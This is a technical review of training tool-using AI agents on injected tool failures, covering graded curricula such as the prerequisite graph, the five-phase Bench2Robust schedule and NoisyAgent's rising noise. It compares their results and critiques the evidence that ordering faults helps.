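Willems, Lahlou and Bengio (2020), in *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning*, found two weaknesses in choosing tasks by learning progress. They trained an agent on three increasingly hard tasks: opening a locked door, opening it and picking up a box, and doing both with a ball in the way. Early on, the agent made no progress on any task, so it spent 66% of its time on the two harder ones, which it couldn't learn yet. Later, it still spent 90% of its time on the first two tasks after it had learned them. An agent that never notices wrong prices would have the first problem, because its pass rate on that fault wouldn't change and the curriculum chooses faults by changes in pass rate.

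Their solution is a directed graph of tasks, in which an arrow from A to B means that it is better to learn A first. Some tasks can have no path between them, so the graph needs only a partial order. For each task $c$, they calculate a mastering rate:

$$\mathcal{M}_c = \frac{\bar r_c - m_c}{M_c - m_c}$$

Here $\bar r_c$ is the learner's recent average score, and $m_c$ and $M_c$ are estimates of the lowest and highest average scores it can get. The attention a task receives is a product of three factors:

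$$a_c = \left(\min_{\text{ancestors}} \mathcal{M}\right)^{p}\left[\delta\,(1-\mathcal{M}_c) + (1-\delta)\,|\hat\beta_c|\right]\left(1-\min_{\text{successors}} \mathcal{M}\right)$$

The first factor is small until the learner has mastered everything that comes before the task. The second is large if the task is not yet learned or if the score is changing quickly ($\hat\beta_c$ is the slope, scaled to at most 1). The third removes attention once the learner has mastered the tasks that come next. Willems and colleagues set $p = 6$ and $\delta = 0.6$. With $p = 6$, the first factor is about 0.016 for a task whose weakest ancestor is 50% mastered and 0.53 for one whose weakest ancestor is 90% mastered. A fifth of each task's attention then goes back to the tasks just before it and 5% goes to those just after, so easier tasks don't disappear from practice.

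One of their test sets has six mazes that they say can't be ordered by difficulty, because the mazes require different abilities. Over ten training runs per method, agents trained by learning progress never scored above zero on any maze. With the graph, the upper quartile of scores was above 0.7 on five of the six mazes halfway through training.

The seven comparisons between the five tool faults can supply such a graph. The curriculum starts with malformed records. Once the agent handles them, the curriculum adds timeouts and permission errors together. It adds silent wrong prices once the agent handles timeouts, even if the agent still can't handle permission errors, and it adds partial writes once the agent handles both.

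An arrow in a severity graph means that one fault is milder than another, not that learning to handle it helps with the other. An agent that learns to repeat a lookup when an order record comes back broken won't necessarily learn to doubt a record that looks normal. A designer could test an arrow by training an agent on the milder fault and testing it on the other. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test with disturbances that steer a model toward the wrong tool. Without training on any kind of disturbance, their model chose correctly in 18.8% of these cases. Training on other kinds raised this to 23.0%, and a training set of the same size that included this kind raised it to 30.3%. Training on other kinds therefore gave just over a third of the gain.

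The designer also has to supply the lowest and highest possible scores. Willems and colleagues used 0 and 0.5 for every task, and their algorithm raises the upper figure if the learner does better but never lowers it. If the scorer gives no credit for stopping after a final refusal, the highest possible pass rate on permission errors is zero, the mastering rate stays at zero, and partial writes get only the small share of attention that earlier types pass on.

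### The designs side by side

| Design | Order needed | What the designer sets by hand | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rates | None between types, but more of one type must not be easier | Thresholds, step, cap on faults per episode | Easy faults hide failure on a hard one, which can then hold back the rest |
| Fixed list | Complete and stable | Order, mastery threshold, share of earlier types | Stalls at a type the agent can't pass |
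| Re-measured list | Complete, but measured | How often and how precisely to measure, easy or hard types first | Chance reorders similar types, and neglected types stay hard |
| Learning progress | None | Number of scores per slope, share of random sampling | Neglects types that haven't started to improve, and lingers on types the agent has nearly learned |
| Prerequisite graph | Partial | Arrows, lowest and highest possible scores | Wrong arrows delay useful practice, and a type nobody can master blocks those after it |

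A designer can also combine the graph with ADR, using the graph to set when a fault type's rate can rise above zero and ADR to widen the range from there. In the trace, this would have kept wrong prices out of the early rounds, when the agent recovered from only half of timeouts. Wrong prices would have entered once the agent handled timeouts well, but they could still have held back the other ranges. Someone would have to choose the graph's arrows as well as the thresholds.

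## What has training on graded tool failures shown?

Agents that train on injected faults generally handle faults better afterwards. It is much less clear whether ordering the faults helps. Of five training studies, two graded their faults, and one of those compared a graded schedule with an ungraded one. The graded schedule scored 1.5 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

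The two studies of graded failures come from separate teams whose first authors are both named Chen. A team at Amazon built *Bench2Robust*, and the other team built NoisyAgent, the training system in *Learning to Act under Noise*.

### Five phases of recovery

Chen and colleagues sort the training episodes of *Bench2Robust* into three scenarios. In the first, no tool is permanently broken, so retrying should eventually work. In the second, the injector blocks one tool for the whole episode, and the agent must get the same result through another. In the third, it blocks every route to finishing the task, and the agent should stop and hand the customer to a person. For the refund agent, the first might be a look-up that times out once, the second a look-up by order number that stays down while a search by customer name still works, and the third a refund tool that stays down with no substitute.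 In every scenario, the nine fault types also occur at random in unblocked tools.

Training moves through five phases:

| Phase | Episodes where the agent must retry / switch / stop | Random faults allowed per episode | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 0% / 0% | 2 | Average reward above 0.25 for three iterations |
| 2 | 80% / 20% / 0% | 2 | Switching rate and pass rate both above 25% |
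| 3 | 60% / 40% / 0% | 5 | Same as phase 2 |
| 4 | 40% / 50% / 10% | 5 | Hands over in more than half of the impossible episodes, takes under 15 turns, and gets no worse at the other two scenarios |
| 5 | 30% / 45% / 25% | 5 | Last phase, which ends early if the agent keeps handing over too often |

The designers chose the order, the mixes and the thresholds by judgement. They treat the thresholds as diagnostic checks and don't claim that an agent has mastered a phase when it moves on. The early thresholds look easy to meet. The agent trains with recovery hints in its instructions, and the untrained model given those hints already passed 36.9% of held-out tasks while facing up to five faults. A completed task earns a reward of up to 1, so the model could probably have met the first threshold almost at once. Chen and colleagues don't report how long each phase lasted.

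The phases were also only one of several training aids. Half of the 16 attempts at each task ran with working tools. Failed attempts earned partial credit for correct steps, because otherwise all the attempts at 38% of the training tasks would have earned the same reward and taught the agent nothing. A penalty kept the agent from drifting too far from the original model. Without it, the agent began repeating itself and training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations. The team did not test what the phases contributed by removing or reordering them.

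### What the training added

These are the pass rates with faults on the 402 held-out tasks, for the main model and for a second one with 8 billion parameters:

| | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| Trained, no hints at test time | 26.4% | 37.4% |
| Untrained, with hints | 36.9% | 39.3% |
| Trained, with hints | 40.8% | 41.4% |

Training alone raised the smaller model's score by 6.3 points, and hints alone raised it by 16.8. When the agent already had the hints, training added 3.9 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger one. Chen and colleagues tested the smaller model five times in each condition, and its scores varied by only 1 to 2 points between tests, so the 3.9-point gain is probably not test noise. But they trained each model only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown. When they also gave the agent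 extra substitute tools, training added 1.9 points to the score with hints, which is within the noise.

Some of the skill carried over to other work. The agent trained only on shop tasks, but without hints it scored 2.7 points higher than the untrained model on airline tasks with faults and 1.5 points higher on a general function-calling benchmark. On telephone support, the difference was within noise.

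The last two phases are the hardest to interpret, because the agent earns no reward for stopping correctly. Only the hints include an instruction to stop when every route has failed. Hand-overs rose from 23.7% of episodes to 33.3% after impossible episodes appeared, but these figures don't separate correct hand-overs from premature ones.

Chen and colleagues also compared their system with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning. On all 1,339 tasks with faults, the untrained model passed 23.2%, supervised fine-tuning passed 24.0%, reinforcement learning passed 23.0%, and the full system passed 45.9%. This is weaker evidence for the curriculum than it looks, because the full system had hints during the test and the ordinary methods did not. The untrained model with hints passed 41.6% of the same tasks, so the training accounts for about 4 points of the 23-point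 gap. The 1,339 tasks also include the 937 that the system trained on.

Chen and colleagues don't say whether the ordinary methods included faults in training, which is the bigger gap in the comparison. If those methods used only working tools, the result means that practising the tasks doesn't teach recovery. If they used the same faults without hints or phases, it means that exposure to faults isn't enough, and that the hints or the phases are essential.

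### Raising the noise when it stops hurting

NoisyAgent grades its disturbances by amount. During training, Chen and colleagues use a second language model to make the simulated user vague, contradictory or long-winded, and to make the tools return errors, truncated replies, misleading replies or replies padded with irrelevant detail. They don't rank these types against one another. They increase the amount of each type separately, whenever the gap between clean and disturbed pass rates for that type falls below 5 points, much like the design that gives each fault type its own range. The designers decided what counts as a more difficult user.

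The gap measures how much the noise hurts the agent, not how good the agent is. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model passed 1.75% of travel-booking tasks without noise and 0.75% with it. By this rule, the 1-point gap means the model has adapted to the noise, although it fails almost every task. On the test tasks, the untrained model's gap was below 5 points in four of the six domains. The schedule may have behaved better during training, where the tasks and noise were different. Automatic domain randomization would avoid this problem because it requires a minimum level of performance.

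The team tested NoisyAgent on *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), a benchmark that disturbs customer-service and ordering tasks in similar ways. Several of the same researchers built both, and the benchmark paper had recommended training that starts with manageable noise. NoisyAgent beat the same algorithm without noise in all six domains at both model sizes, by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the one with 32 billion parameters. It also led by 1.3 and 1.8 points on undisturbed tasks. Since the training mixes user noise with tool noise, these gains can't be credited to tool faults alone.

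The noise training seems to have helped agents finish what they started. In one test, a customer asks to return a keyboard and a mouse from two orders while the tools intermittently fail. The untrained model finds both orders and gets her confirmation, but then starts recommending desk lamps, while the trained model makes both returns. In 78% of the 23 shop tasks that only the trained model completed, the untrained model likewise collected the information it needed but never acted on it.

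### The one comparison of schedules

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of NoisyAgent one at a time, using the smaller model on food-delivery tasks:

| Training | Pass rate on disturbed tasks | Pass rate on undisturbed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Without noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Noise of fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
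| Noise on a rising schedule | 21.50% | 22.25% |

On disturbed tasks, the full system scored 5.5 points higher than training without noise. Noise of fixed difficulty gave 4.0 of those points, and the schedule added the other 1.5. The scores are consistent with a test of 100 tasks with four attempts at each, which would make 1.5 points equal to 6 passes out of 400. The standard error of such a difference is about 2.8 points if the attempts are independent, so the schedule's true effect could easily be zero or 5 points. The 4.0-point gain from fixed noise isn't conclusive by itself either, but the twelve wins out of twelve in the main results support it.

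Besides the order, the schedule changed how much noise the agent met and how hard that noise was on average. Chen and colleagues don't say what difficulty they used for the fixed version. If it was too hard, a milder fixed level might have done as well as the schedule.

The proportion of noisy attempts seems to have mattered more. When every attempt was noisy, the trained model did barely better than the untrained one, even on undisturbed tasks. This result may overstate the effect, because the schedule works by comparing clean attempts with noisy ones, and it's unclear how it could run without clean attempts.

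The two graded studies use algorithms that compare clean attempts with faulty ones differently, which may matter too. Suppose the refund agent passes six of eight attempts with working tools and two of eight with faults. *Bench2Robust* scores all 16 attempts together. Subtracting the 50% average and dividing by the standard deviation gives every success a score of +1. NoisyAgent scores the two groups separately, so a success with faults scores +1.73 and a success with working tools scores +0.58. Its training therefore gives about three times as much weight to a successful recovery as to an ordinary success. Neither team reports trying both methods on the same faults.

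### Faults in no particular order

The other three studies train on faults or disturbances without grading them, and two of them give a cleaner view of what exposure does.

Zhou and colleagues took an existing recipe for training a 3-billion-parameter model and replaced its 4,000 clean examples with their even mix of 16 disturbances, which contains no runtime errors such as timeouts. When tools failed with runtime errors, the model trained on clean examples scored 31.5 points lower than with working tools. ToolRL-DR, the model trained on the mix, scored 23.1 points lower. Zhou and colleagues describe this as closing about 27% of the gap on errors the model had never trained on.

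The untrained model changes this picture, because its drop was already only 23.7 points. Training on clean examples had widened the gap, and training on disturbed ones brought it back to roughly where it began. Pass rates with runtime errors show the same thing more directly:

| Model | Pass rate with runtime errors |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.1% |
| Trained on clean examples | 32.3% |
| Trained on disturbed examples | 41.2% |

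About half of the 9-point advantage over clean training therefore comes from repairing damage that clean training had done, and the rest is improvement over the untrained model. Zhou and colleagues attribute the transfer to a stronger habit of retrying. Their counts support this, since failures in which the model wrote text instead of calling a tool fell from 380 to about 240, while failures with a wrong call rose from 428 to about 462. A second version, trained on roughly half clean and half disturbed examples, had almost the same drop (23.2 points), so doubling the share of disturbed examples made almost no difference to runtime errors.

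In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) used supervised learning to train agents to recover from tool failures. They took recordings of agents using tools, injected failures from seven error classes, cut each recording off at the failure, and had GPT-5 write the recovery. This gave them more than 50,000 examples, and they put extra weight on the recovery steps in training. The seven classes are unordered. When the trained agent meets an error, PALADIN also finds the most similar of about 55 stored failures and carries out the recovery listed for it.

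The table gives the share of failures each model recovered from. The second column is for a model trained only on successful recordings, and the third is for PALADIN without its stored failures.

| Model | Untrained | Successes only | PALADIN, training only | PALADIN, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
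| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| AM-Thinking | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

For three of the models, training on examples of recovery raised scores by about 30 to 40 points more than training on examples of success. For Llama, it gave no extra gain until the stored failures were added. These gains are much larger than those in the reinforcement learning studies, but GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so agents may have scored higher partly because they recovered the way GPT-5 would.

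*Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to difficulty that can be adjusted by degrees. Its system, COVERT, starts from simple tool-use examples with known answers and makes them harder in six ways. Some of these can be adjusted by amount, such as the number of irrelevant tools, the length of the noise around a reply, or how indirectly the user refers to something. For faulty tool replies, the only setting is the "error mode", which is a list, so COVERT has the same divide between amounts and kinds.

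COVERT rewards an agent for reporting a failure. If a tool returns "Connection error", the agent should say so instead of inventing an answer, and a language model judges whether it did. Training with COVERT raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 56.5% to 59.9% on one tool-use benchmark and from 53.0% to 59.3% on another. However, the first benchmark uses working tools, and the model's score on its longer conversations fell from 15.6% to 14.9%. The gains show that training on disturbed examples can improve ordinary tool use, but they don't show that it improves recovery.

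### Order or exposure?

None of these studies seems to have trained agents on the same faults in graded, shuffled and reversed order, so the benefit of ordering tool faults is unproven. The evidence for training on disturbances is stronger, since agents that practised on them beat comparable agents that didn't in NoisyAgent, ToolRL-DR and most of the PALADIN results.

A simple way to test whether the order matters would be to train one agent on a graded schedule and save the fault settings of every episode. A second agent would get the same list in random order, and a third would get it in reverse. Any difference between the three would then come from the order, because the total exposure is the same. The list has to fix the faults for each episode, so that an agent that makes more calls doesn't encounter more of them.

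The amount of computing required may explain why nobody in these studies has done it. If the schedule really adds 1.5 points at a pass rate near 20%, detecting that gain at two standard errors takes about 5,700 test episodes per schedule, 14 times as many as NoisyAgent's comparison seems to have used. Results also vary between training runs, so each schedule needs several. A NoisyAgent run for the smaller model takes 32 high-end processors for three to five days, so 15 runs, five per schedule, would take 45 to 75 days. Zhou and colleagues trained their model in 9.3 hours on two workstation processors, so 15 of their runs would take about six days. However, their examples are fixed text, so a tool can't fail partway through a task.

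Ordering faults may help less here than it did in robotics. The robot hand and the Minecraft agent both gained from starting easy, but both began with almost no skill. A language model starts with much more, and even the small untrained model in *Bench2Robust* passed a fifth of its faulty episodes, so it gets some successes to learn from without a gentle start. An order might still help with faults that almost always make the model fail at first, such as a tool that stays broken, but an average over all faults would be least likely to show gains on these episodes.

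### Grading the response instead of the fault

In *Bench2Robust*, Chen and colleagues grade episodes by what the agent must do to recover, so the phases don't require ranking timeouts against malformed replies. All nine fault types are present from the first phase.

Retrying, switching and stopping have a logical order that a list of fault types lacks, because each step uses the one before. In a switching episode, the working tools still fail at random, so the agent still needs to retry, and it also has to recognise when retrying is no longer worthwhile. In an impossible episode, it should stop only after trying both. A timeout can belong to any of the three scenarios, depending on how long it lasts and what other tools exist. This suggests that designers may find it easier to order the responses they want to teach than the faults that call for them, although nobody has tested whether agents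 learn these responses better in this order.

The order also leaves out some responses, including checking. When a tool returns a wrong price without an error, the agent has to think to check the price before it can deal with the fault by retrying, switching or stopping. *Bench2Robust* has no phase for checking, and its silent faults are in the random mix throughout.

*Bench2Robust* puts retrying first partly because a second call after an explicit fault is harmless there. With a real refund tool, a second call could pay the customer twice, so checking whether the first call went through would have to come before retrying, even though retrying is the easiest response to teach.
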